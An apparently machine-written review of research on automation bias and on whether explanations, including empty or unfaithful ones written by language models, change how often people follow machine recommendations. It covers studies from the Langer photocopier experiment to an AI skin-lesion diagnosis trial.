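# Acting on machine recommendations one cannot explain: how stated reasons shape compliance

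## Following advice without knowing the reasons: terms and measures

A machine recommendation is computer output that suggests a choice, belief or action to a person but leaves that person to act. Navigation apps make such recommendations, as do programs that mark suspicious areas on medical scans, score loan applicants or suggest films. The recipient can rarely inspect the calculation. The recommendation sometimes comes with a sentence of explanation, but often with none. Psychologists and engineers have studied people in this position since the 1990s, and much of their work bears on whether people follow such advice because it is good, because it comes with a reason, or because they see no alternative.

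A navigation app shows a driver on a motorway an arrow towards the next exit and the words "heavy traffic ahead". Those words are the stated reason, the one that a system or the institution behind it gives for a recommendation. The actual reason is whatever produced the arrow inside the software, such as forty phones aboard a parked coach that registered as a traffic jam. The perceived reason is what a person believes the system's reason to be, whether or not anyone stated it. The driver, for example, remembers that there is a football match in town and assumes that the app is steering cars around the crowd. When the driver turns off, an observer who sees only the turn cannot tell which belief prompted it.

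An explanation is faithful if the stated reason matches the actual reason, though it can still be false. The message on the driver's screen is faithful because an estimate of heavy traffic did produce the arrow, but false because the road is clear. If the app had picked the exit because a restaurant chain paid to have drivers sent past, the same message would have been unfaithful even on a day with a real jam. Faithfulness is a particular worry with language models, the text-producing AI systems behind chatbots, because they can supply a fluent reason for almost anything. A reason written in such fluent prose is a narrative explanation. Psychologists use the term placebic explanation for a sentence that has the form of a reason but adds no information, such as "take this exit because your route uses it". An arrow with no words is a black-box recommendation.

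### Acts, attitudes and knowledge

Compliance is the act of doing what the system recommends, whether or not it is right. Following a wrong recommendation is overreliance, and deciding against a recommendation, right or wrong, is an override. Trust is an attitude, usually defined as the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) takes this definition from the engineers Lee and See. Understanding is knowing why the system recommends what it does and where it tends to fail.

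Any of these can occur without the others. A driver late for a flight may take the exit the app recommends while thinking the app is unreliable, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier findings that people accept advice from systems they have reservations about. Feeling that one understands is also an unreliable sign of understanding. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research on office work with language models in which fluent help went together with a strong sense of understanding and the least learning.

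Researchers often measure only one of behavior, intention and perceived influence. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a comparison of chat-based and graphical decision support for industrial tasks, measures intention. It reports how willing participants said they were to rely on the system in later tasks, but not whether they accepted particular recommendations. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) records on each trial whether the participant followed right advice, followed wrong advice or overrode either, and uses a separate questionnaire to measure how much participants think the AI influenced them. These two measures can differ, since a participant can follow nearly every recommendation and still sincerely report that the AI hardly influenced them.

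### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated output over contrary information or one's own checks. Research on it began in aviation. By the mid-1990s, airliner computers could hold a course, calculate fuel-efficient routes, diagnose malfunctions and recommend decisions, as Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) described in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka distinguished two errors people make when relying on such systems. A commission error is acting on wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. An omission error is missing a problem because the system failed to flag it.

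Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA from later in the decade, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students sat at a simulated flight display, kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button at each waypoint on a map and watched gauges for readings in the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and named the correct response. Skitka told these students that the aid could err but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. On six of the 100 events the aid stayed silent, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and the students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six instructions.

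These students underestimated the aid, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94%. Yet in the same session they followed it too readily. They still did better overall than students without the aid, handling about 89 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 84.

In a second experiment, Skitka tested several remedies with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Adding a second crew member made no difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Training students that they must check every instruction did not reliably help. Explicitly warning them about the two errors cut the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not help them catch events that the aid failed to announce.

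Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey used the term in the title of a 2015 paper. They found that people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it outperforms humans overall, as Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recount in *Bias in the Loop*. Human-factors researchers had earlier distinguished misuse, which is relying on unreliable automation, from disuse, which is neglecting automation that works. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) traces this distinction to a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley.

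### One hundred questions

In a hypothetical test, an adviser answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 80 right. When it gives no reasons, people follow 72 of the 80 right answers and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. Their compliance is 80%, and their accuracy is 84%, because they also answer correctly on the 12 questions where they reject wrong advice. When the adviser adds a reason to each answer, people follow 78 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones. Compliance rises to 94%, but accuracy falls to 82%, because people follow six more right answers and eight more wrong ones.

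In general terms, let *q* be the share of recommendations that are right, *a* the share of right recommendations that people follow and *b* the share of wrong ones that they follow. Then:

- compliance = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*
- accuracy = *qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*)

Following wrong advice raises compliance and lowers accuracy by the same amount. Adding reasons therefore improves decisions only if *q* times the rise in *a* exceeds (1 − *q*) times the rise in *b*. In the example, these products are 0.8 × 0.075 = 0.06 and 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.08, so the reasons lower accuracy. If the adviser were right on 95 questions in 100, the same two rises would increase accuracy from 88.5% to about 93.6%. Because compliance can rise whether decisions improve or worsen, it can't be used alone to judge the effect of reasons.

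*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that if an adviser is right two times in three and people follow it two times in three, their accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which recommendations they override. For the adviser in the example, 80% compliance is consistent with any accuracy between 60% and 100%. As compliance nears 100%, the range narrows toward the adviser's own accuracy. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns that people who accept everything from an accurate system will score well without showing that they can tell its good advice from its bad.

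### Pathologists, cadets and annotators

Measured rates of overreliance vary widely. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of cells in a tissue image that were tumour cells. Each expert judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, the same 20 with an AI estimate on the screen. The display also marked the cells the software had detected and showed prototype images as an explanation, so the recommendation was not a black box. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the tumour share that direct DNA sequencing requires.

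In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI help (about 7%), an expert who had been right alone switched to the wrong side, in agreement with the AI. In another 29, the expert switched from wrong to right. Although harmful reversals outnumbered helpful ones, the experts' average distance from the true percentage shrank with AI help, from 13.6 to 11.7 points with unlimited time and from 15.3 to 12.2 under a ten-second countdown. Harmful reversals were no more frequent under the countdown, but they landed further from the truth. Nobody repeated the task without AI, so some of the reversals may just reflect the ordinary difference between two readings of a hard image.

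In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries, all 25 or younger with some university education. Participants classified an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In the easier rounds where the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, the public switched to a wrong recommendation 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice far more often, at 45.1% and 44.4% respectively. Such underreliance also seems more common than overreliance elsewhere, according to a 2025 review cited in *AI, Take the Wheel*.

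Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the cadets' lower rate of overreliance. But the groups also differed in other ways. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely above chance, and took the test three years earlier. The gap in overreliance remains after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, though such an adjustment is weaker than random assignment. More relevant to stated reasons, the researchers described some advisers as extensively tested for the task and others as still in testing. Cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often for the tested advisers, while the public switched about equally often for both.

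The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment with contributions from over 100 experts, cites the largest of these experiments as evidence that people correct an AI's errors less often when correction takes effort or when they think well of AI (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In that experiment, Beck and colleagues had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers presented each figure as an AI's reading of the table, but they had prepared all the figures by hand and planted errors in some. Half the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure.

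Those workers let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the workers' characteristics. Extra effort increased compliance without making decisions worse. The result on attitudes is a correlation, and only 1,230 of the workers had filled in the attitude survey. Neither a bonus for the most accurate workers nor starting the session with three right or three wrong suggestions made a difference. Because every worker saw suggestions, the experiment cannot show how many of the mistakes people would have made without them.

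### Why the rates are not comparable

The percentages for pathologists (7%), the public (9%) and cadets (4%) have different denominators, so they don't show that cadets are the most careful. Many researchers hold that reliance can be observed only when person and machine disagree. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines it as Pr[*a* = *y*ᴬᴵ | *y*ᴬᴵ ≠ *y*ᴴ], the probability that the final decision *a* matches the AI's recommendation *y*ᴬᴵ, given that the human recommendation *y*ᴴ was different.

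To see what this does to the numbers, return to the 100 questions and suppose that people, left alone, would have agreed with the adviser on 64 of its right answers and 6 of its wrong ones, and that they never drop an answer which the adviser shares. That leaves 30 disagreements, and in 14 of them the adviser is wrong. The same behaviour now yields four different rates of overreliance:

| Count | Out of | Without reasons | With reasons |
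|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations followed | 20 wrong recommendations | 40% | 80% |
| Right answers given up | 14 disagreements with the adviser wrong | 14% | 71% |
| Right answers given up | 30 disagreements | 7% | 33% |
| Right answers given up | 100 questions | 2% | 10% |

Rosbach and colleagues divide by all cases, as in the bottom row. Kahn and colleagues divide by disagreements for their headline figures. When they restrict the analysis to wrong advice, they use their model to estimate rates of 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets, about double the headline figures. Beck and colleagues and Skitka both count as in the top row. The students in Skitka's study obeyed 65% of wrong instructions.

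A common denominator would not be enough to make the studies comparable. Beck and colleagues scored their workers on seven figures, four of which were wrong, whereas Skitka's aid rarely erred, and people have less reason to check an aid that is nearly always right. Participants matter too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not had experts doing tasks from their own field, while several of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer.

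Errors also differ in how hard they are to spot. Beck and colleagues planted some figures with wrong digits, some from the wrong row or year of the table, and some that were wrong only under the accounting rules printed at the foot of the screen. Workers let through 18% of the wrong digits, about 23% of the misplaced figures and 69% of the errors that required them to apply the rules.

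## Reasons that say nothing: a photocopier, a meal planner and an evacuation robot

If people follow a recommendation simply because it comes with a reason, an empty reason should work about as well as a good one. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) describes the best-known test of this idea, which involved a photocopier and no computer advice. The term "placebic explanations", meaning empty reasons like these, comes from that paper.

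The experiment took place in a university library in New York. When someone put papers on the copying machine, an experimenter walked over and asked to go first, using one of three wordings. The basic request was "Excuse me, I have 5 pages. May I use the xerox machine?" A second version added "because I have to make copies", which gave no new information, since nobody wants a copying machine for anything else. The third added "because I'm in a rush". The experimenter had either 5 or 20 pages, and the researchers called the favour small if the other person had more pages to copy than the experimenter, and large if they had fewer. The 120 participants did not know they were in an experiment.

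| Wording | Agreed, small favour | Agreed, large favour | Agreed, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | 9 of 15 (60%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 37.5% |
| Empty reason | 14 of 15 (93%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 50% |
| Real reason | 15 of 16 (94%) | 10 of 24 (42%) | 62.5% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for a small favour but had no effect for a large one. Langer and colleagues had predicted this. They thought people handle small requests by following a script, in which they agree if given a reason, and listen to the reason itself only when agreeing would inconvenience them.

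### What the photocopier study can bear

Three-quarters of the people who were asked for a large favour with an empty reason refused, but later writers mostly reported the first column and left out the second. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote that people at the copier accepted almost any statement with the form of an explanation. The linguist Mark Liberman criticised this reading in *Generalization and truth* (2009). A business book from 2023 attributes the effect to the word "because" itself.

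The evidence in the first column is also weak. In *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman reanalysed the numbers. With both sizes of favour pooled, the empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 11 points, so the data are compatible with no effect. For small favours alone, the rise is 33 points with a standard error of 14. That passes the usual test for statistical significance, but it comes from 30 people and is one of several comparisons that the researchers could have stressed. The claim that an empty reason works only for small favours depends on a reliable difference between the two columns, and Gelman's estimate of that difference, 33 points with a standard error of 19, does not pass the same test.

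The design also has weaknesses. One of the two experimenters knew the hypothesis. And because the size of the favour depended partly on how much the other person had to copy, people in the "small favour" group tended to have long copying jobs, and may have differed from the rest in patience or hurry.

Valerie Folkes returned to requests at copying machines in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985). In the first study, fewer people let someone go ahead who said "because I don't want to wait" than someone who said "because I feel really sick". Two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, compared weak reasons like the first with the requests used in 1978. Fewer people again agreed when given the weak reasons, and neither study reproduced the original result. Folkes concluded that people at a copier do listen to the reason.

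Langer and colleagues replied that these results did not change their position, which had always been that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. That is a fair description of their paper, but it is a much weaker claim than the one that made the paper famous, and it is hard to test without a way to predict when people will be mindful. Folkes had changed the wordings, so the studies were only a partial replication. Gelman looked for an exact replication nearly fifty years after the original study and found none.

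A request for a favour also differs from a recommendation because the stranger at the copier stands to gain, while an adviser at least claims to be helping the person advised. Separate evidence is therefore needed on whether empty reasons work for machine advice.

### A salad for someone who dislikes salad

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people with backgrounds in IT used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother, a 47-year-old nurse who wanted to lose weight. She liked salad least of all foods and wanted to eat something else if that would not affect the result too much. The app recommended a salad for lunch and offered two alternatives.

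Ten participants saw no explanations. Another ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm" and, later, a claim that the recommended meal would bring the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The last ten were told that the app used age, weight and height to work out calorie needs and nutritional values, and how certain each recommendation was. The researchers had scripted every recommendation by hand, so none of these explanations was literally true.

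Nobody in the first group chose the salad, but four people in the group with empty reasons and four in the group with real ones did.

A study with thirty participants can show that an effect like this is worth a larger study, but not much more. If the empty reasons made no difference, a gap as large as 0 out of 10 against 4 out of 10 would arise by chance about 9 times in 100 (the two-sided *p*-value in Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts). Combining the two groups that saw explanations gives 8 out of 20 against 0 out of 10 and lowers this to about 3 in 100, but that comparison is no longer specific to empty reasons. The study is even less able to show that empty and real reasons work equally well. A count of 4 out of 10 could come from a true rate of 15% or 70%, so two identical counts of this size could hide a large difference.

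Another difficulty is that the empty sentence about the salad wasn't quite empty. It promised the best result, which the scenario had made the thing that could outweigh the mother's dislike. All four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for her. Three others said they noticed the promise but decided to respect her tastes anyway. These people had read the sentence and weighed it, which is the opposite of what the script theory describes. The word "since" may have added nothing to the promise itself.

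The groups differed more in their questionnaire answers than in their choices. Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of those who saw empty explanations and all ten who saw real ones. Eight people who saw empty explanations felt they understood how the app processed the data, compared with six of those who saw real explanations, which included some information about the processing.

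### A robot that had already gone wrong

People sometimes follow a machine that gives no reason. In a 2016 experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues, people in a staged emergency followed a guide robot that had already made mistakes in front of them and did not explain itself. Alan Wagner, a member of that team, later studied what happens when such a robot does give reasons, with Nayyar, Zoloty and others, in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2020).

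This time the building was a computer simulation, and the participants were online workers. A robot first led each of them to a meeting room by a poor route that included a figure of eight around office cubicles. Then an alarm went off. The robot pointed to an exit on the right while a crowd of animated characters ran to the left. The researchers compared four messages, with about 60 people for each, and took data for a silent robot from an earlier experiment in the same simulation.

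| The robot's message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| "Excuse me, would you like to follow me?" | 22% |
| The same, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The same, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The same, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

Nayyar and colleagues warn that an empty reason doubles the share of people who follow a faulty robot, from 12% when the robot is silent to 25%. But the robot that says "because I am a robot" also makes a polite request, and the request alone accounts for most of the rise, with 22% following. The copier experiment is best matched by comparing the request alone with the request plus the empty reason, a difference of two people. Even the gap between 12% and 25% is not statistically significant, as the researchers acknowledge in their conclusion.

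The informative reason significantly increased compliance. Twice as many people followed the robot that said it knew the closest exit as followed the one that only asked. A much longer message, in which the robot described its camera and its knowledge of the building, persuaded no more people than the short reason and slowed their escape by about seven seconds.

People responded to content and ignored padding, but the most persuasive reason was false, since both exits in the simulation were equally far away. It was also unfaithful, because the robot headed right only on its programmers' instructions. Participants had just watched the robot lose its way on the same floor, but they had no means of finding out that its reason was false or unfaithful.

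The silent robot also did far worse here than Robinette's results would suggest. One likely cause is the crowd, which 78% of participants ran with when the robot said nothing. Another is that the fire was simulated on a home computer and threatened nobody. Wagner's group had planned to repeat the experiment with physical robots in an office, but postponed it because of the COVID-19 pandemic. They expected empty reasons to have more influence under real stress, but this is still a guess.

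### When reasons change opinions and not choices

In other experiments, people who were given reasons behaved much like people who weren't. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) describes one run at the University of Bremen with 80 online participants. They listened to short clips of ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries, read the lyrics and guessed whether each song had come first or last. They then saw the predictions of a supposed AI, which was right exactly half the time, and could change their answers.

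Half the participants also saw a narrative explanation for each prediction. The researchers had picked a random line from the lyrics and asked ChatGPT to explain why that line had determined the prediction. One explanation praised the "sense of determination and perseverance" in a line of an Austrian song. Unlike "because I have to make copies", these explanations had plenty of content, but none of it was related to how the prediction was made.

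Spillner and colleagues report that fewer people followed the AI when it gave such made-up explanations. Seven of 40 switched to its answer at least once, compared with 10 of 40 in the group without explanations. Chance could easily produce a gap of three people, and on average both groups switched in 8% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. The explanations persuaded few people, if any, but these results don't show that they put people off. Before seeing any explanation, the group that received them had also taken longer over its first guesses and got more of them right (70% against 63%), so its members may have had better grounds for keeping their answers.

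Reported trust moved slightly in the other direction. On a questionnaire scored from −2 to 2, median trust was −0.22 with explanations and −0.55 without, though only 31 people filled it in. Most of those who commented on the explanations found them at least somewhat plausible. Some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery, although an AI working from the artist, country and lyrics would have had no information about it. No participant pointed this out.

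Written reasons can be far more persuasive than this. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants with no experience of AI who saw text explanations switched to the AI's answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% of the time when it was wrong. For those with experience of AI, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%. Vague explanations also convinced lay people in an experiment on diagnosing skin lesions. The Bremen participants, by contrast, were mostly young and familiar with tools like ChatGPT, and they were judging pop songs, a task for which few people feel they need expert help.

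Professionals judging their own work may not need much help either. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a program that suggests changes to a hospital ward's shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off when the ward is expected to be overstaffed. Their 16 participants, 12 of them ward managers or assistant managers, accepted or declined six suggestions without explanations and six with them. The explanations were short and faithful, and each named the problem the change would reduce most, for example "reduction of overstaffing".

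Participants accepted 4.44 suggestions on average without explanations and 4.50 with them, and their confidence in their decisions hardly changed. But eye-tracking glasses showed that, with explanations, the median share of viewing time spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%, while the share spent on the list of suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7%.

Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the explanations reduced the need to check the plan by eye. If so, giving a reason can make people check less even when it doesn't change compliance, which would matter when the program is wrong. But the explanations also gave people more to read in one part of the screen, so the plan's share of viewing time could fall even if people looked at it for just as long. The average time spent on the plan dropped from 124 to 104 seconds, but with so few people the difference wasn't statistically reliable.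 Nobody had marked the suggestions as right or wrong, so we can't tell from the study whether the staff overlooked anything.

Satisfaction is an even poorer guide to how much a reason has helped its reader. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 Americans to choose when people in made-up scenarios should start drawing Social Security, the US public pension, to receive the most money over their lives. Everyone practised on ten scenarios and saw the best answer after each. One group also received explanations based on how the answer depended on factors such as lifespan and marriage, and another received explanations that added nothing. Everyone then answered ten new scenarios without help.

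The group with useful explanations made smaller errors than the group with empty ones, which did no better than people who saw no explanations. Yet the two groups rated their explanations as equally satisfying, so a company that surveys its users about its explanations could conclude that worthless ones are good. The experiment measured learning, not compliance, because people saw the explanations after they had answered.

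*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) seems to tie these findings together, but its readers were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, standing in for people. It reports that having an explanation raises the reader's confidence, whatever the explanation says. The models estimated how far off a forecast of a household's weekly electricity use was, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Average confidence was 3.81 with no narrative explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with one written about a different week. Accuracy stayed between 45% and 48%.

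Even for these models the evidence is modest. The rise with the mismatched text narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance, and that text, a fluent account of the wrong week, was no more empty than the Bremen ones. A stronger result came from a task where the researchers corrupted the data behind some forecasts. The models flagged 30% of these forecasts as unreliable when they saw only the numbers, and 15% when they also read a narrative explanation that made sense of them. Lukassen and colleagues think the effect could be larger in people, but they describe their findings as analogues of human behaviour and call for studies with human readers.

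### Inattention, politeness or a fair inference

Langer and colleagues attributed the copier result to inattention. Their best evidence may be a lesser-known experiment in the same paper, in which they sent 40 secretaries a memo that asked only to be returned to Room 238, which did not exist. The researchers had searched wastepaper baskets and found that most memos in the building were unsigned requests. Nine of the ten secretaries who received the memo in that form returned it, compared with 18 of the 30 who received a signed version or a demand. The difference is significant only on a one-sided test. Even a secretary who did think about the memo might have concluded that someone in Room 238 wanted it and that returning it was quicker than asking.

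Inattention is also hard to reconcile with Folkes's results, in which the quality of the reason mattered, and with the fact that some people chose the salad because of what the app had promised.

Politeness, rather than inattention, could explain the copier results. Refusing someone who has given a reason feels ruder than refusing a bare request, because it also means rejecting the reason. Waiting while someone copies five pages is little trouble, and people are less willing to be polite when the favour is larger. Langer and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by posting a pointless questionnaire to 40 doctors and 40 other Manhattan residents. Doctors returned it more often when the covering letter had a familiar form (55% against 32%), while the other residents did not (20% against 37%), and the researchers took this as a sign of habit. But doctors responded most often to the most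 courteous letter, a signed request with thanks, which 7 out of 10 answered.

If people comply with empty reasons out of politeness, those reasons should have less effect when they come from a machine, which people worry less about offending. Two studies that Shymanski and colleagues summarise fit this prediction. Bingjie Liu found that empty explanations increased trust when people thought a human had written them, but not when they thought a machine had. Lee and colleagues found that such explanations made decisions to remove online posts seem less biased if the moderator was human, but not if it was an AI. However, Pias and colleagues found that empty explanations made people agree with an AI classifier considerably more often than no explanation did.

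A third account assumes that the listener is sensible. People who give a reason usually have one, so even a clumsy reason is evidence of a real need. Suppose that 200 strangers ask to go first at a copier and that half of them have a pressing need. Of the 100 who do, 10 give no reason, 30 say only that they have to make copies and 60 say they are in a rush. Of the 100 who don't, the numbers are 85, 10 and 5. Then a stranger who gives no reason has a pressing need about 11% of the time, one who gives the empty reason 75% of the time, and one who claims to be in a rush 92% of the time. A listener who grants small favours when a need is more likely than not, and large ones only when it is at least 80% likely, will accept the empty reason for five pages but not for twenty. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the direction of the 1978 results while assuming that the listener pays attention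 throughout.

This account also fits Folkes, because someone who says "I don't want to wait" all but admits to having no pressing need. It offers a separate explanation for Liu's and Lee's findings too. The presence of a reason suggests good grounds only if people who have good grounds are more likely to give a reason than people who don't. A person at a copier has to come up with the words, and some people without a good reason will stay silent, but software displays whatever its designers put in the template. The nutrition app's line about the algorithm would have fitted any meal, and for the Bremen study ChatGPT wrote a reason for each possible verdict on every song before anyone made a guess. When a system attaches a reason to every recommendation, good or bad, the presence of a reason is no evidence that the recommendation is good, and the reader can judge only by the reason's content.

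## Diagnosing skin lesions with four kinds of explanation

Judging a reason by its content takes some knowledge of the subject. Anyone told that a mole has an irregular border can look at the border, but few people know how irregular a harmless mole's border can be. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested AI diagnoses with several kinds of reasons on people without medical training and, in a parallel experiment, on doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

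In the first experiment, 623 lay people read a short lesson on how melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, differs from harmless moles in symmetry, border, colour and size. Each then judged 12 photographs drawn from a pool in which half showed melanomas. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right about exactly ten of the 12 for every participant, and they did not change any of the AI's answers.

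A random draw gave each participant one of four displays:

- the AI's prediction and its level of confidence, with no reason (a black-box recommendation)
- the prediction with a heat map of the areas that had contributed to it
- the prediction with three similar photographs that had the same diagnosis
- the prediction with a few lines of text explaining it

An image classifier labelled each photograph. To produce the narrative explanations, the researchers then gave the photograph and the label to GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, and told it to explain the diagnosis to a lay person in short bullet points. GPT-4V received no information about how the classifier had reached its answer, so its explanation could match the actual basis for the label only by luck. It wrote reasons for wrong labels just as it did for right ones.

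### Bigger gains and bigger losses

With AI help, the lay participants' average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The changes for each display, in percentage points, were:

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

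Displays that helped people more when the AI was right also hurt them more when it was wrong. The text seems to have made people follow the AI more often in both cases. If it had helped them tell good advice from bad, it would have increased the gains without increasing the losses.

Compared with the bare prediction, text explanations increased both the gain from right advice and the loss from wrong advice, but neither increase was significant on its own (*p* = 0.18 and 0.11). The gap between the effects of right and wrong advice was 34.5 points with text and 23.2 with the bare prediction, a significant difference (*p* = 0.03).

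Nearly all the improvement came from participants mistaking fewer harmless moles for melanomas. With AI help, they recognised harmless moles about 11 percentage points more often. Their accuracy on melanomas rose by only half a point, which could be chance.

### Why weak text persuaded people

One of the photographs showed a dysplastic nevus, a harmless but unusual-looking mole. The classifier misclassified it as a melanoma, and GPT-4V generated reasons, including "The shape of one half does not match the other half". The mole did have abnormal features, which the explanation described as the asymmetry, colouring and border of a melanoma. A dermatologist would know that some harmless moles also look like this. The participants knew little about skin lesions and had just learned a checklist that includes asymmetry as a warning sign, so the explanation matched what they knew.

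Xu and colleagues found that the text rarely contained invented signs. More often it cited a criterion that the photograph met only partly or unclearly. They suggest that text persuades because it takes less work than the other displays. People have to interpret a heat map or compare similar photographs, while the text already connects what is in the picture to a conclusion. They also suggest that naming a feature changes what people see, so someone who reads "irregular border" looks again at an ambiguous edge and finds it irregular. Unlike a placebic explanation, the text made claims that participants could try to check, but reading it may have influenced what they saw when they checked.

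Three dermatologists rated the heat maps, similar photographs and texts for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right but its explanation scored poorly, participants gained about 11 points more from text than from heat maps and 9 points more than from similar photographs. In the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

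The ratings are weaker evidence for that claim, because the researchers did not assign good and poor text to photographs at random. GPT-4V may have written its vaguest explanations for photographs with unclear signs, where lay people also have most reason to rely on the AI. Still, nothing in the results suggests that lay people discounted poor text. And when the AI was wrong, those who read text were worse than the others at sensing which answers to doubt.

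### How accurate the AI has to be

Because the AI was right five times in six, the larger losses with text did not cancel out the larger gains. With *q* again as the share of recommendations that are right, the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, is:

- with text: 13.4*q* − 21.1(1 − *q*)
- with the bare prediction: 8.6*q* − 14.6(1 − *q*)

At *q* = 10/12, these come to about 7.7 and 4.7, which match the measured 7.7 and 4.8 apart from rounding. Out of 12 photographs, a typical person with text got 1.34 more right where the AI was correct and 0.42 fewer right where it was wrong.

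If people went on following the AI at the same rates whatever its accuracy, the results for other values of *q* would be:

| AI accuracy | Change with text | Change with bare prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | +11.7 | +7.4 |
| 83.3% | +7.7 | +4.7 |
| 70% | +3.1 | +1.6 |
| 60% | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| 50% | −3.9 | −3.0 |

The two formulas are equal when 4.8*q* = 6.5(1 − *q*), which gives *q* ≈ 0.58, so text would beat the bare prediction only if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. At 58% accuracy, however, both displays leave people about 1.3 points worse off than with no AI. The bare prediction helps only when the AI's accuracy is above 63%, and text helps only above 61%. On these figures, text is therefore the better choice whenever either display helps.

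That conclusion depends on counting all errors equally, but a missed melanoma can be fatal, which makes it far worse than an unnecessary visit to the doctor after a false alarm. If each right answer lost to bad advice does *k* times as much harm as each right answer gained does good, then at 83.3% accuracy the bare prediction becomes the better display once *k* exceeds about 3.7. A ratio that high is plausible because the gains in this experiment were mostly avoided false alarms.

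The assumption that compliance stays constant is also doubtful. These participants saw only two errors each, but people who used an AI that was wrong four times in ten would probably notice and grow more sceptical. Xu and colleagues report that their AI did poorly with atypical symptoms and unexpected features in the photograph. A less accurate AI would also misclassify ordinary moles, and a lay person might catch some of those errors. Finally, the break-even point is calculated from the two differences that were not significant on their own, so the true value could be well above or below 58%.

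### Doctors naming a disease

The second experiment included 153 primary care physicians who had practiced for an average of six years. For each of 12 photographs, they typed the three diagnoses they thought most likely. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions, including eczema and Lyme disease. The AI was correct about 79% of the time. Without AI, the physicians' first choice was correct in only 11.5% of cases.

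The text display, which helped lay people most, helped the doctors least. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), an account of the published version, reports an improvement of 17.7 points with text and 25.8 with the bare prediction. The difference is not statistically significant. According to the preprint, the data are compatible with text being anywhere from 21 points worse than the bare prediction to 4 points better. The 153 doctors were divided among four displays and two orders of presentation, so each combination had only about 19 people.

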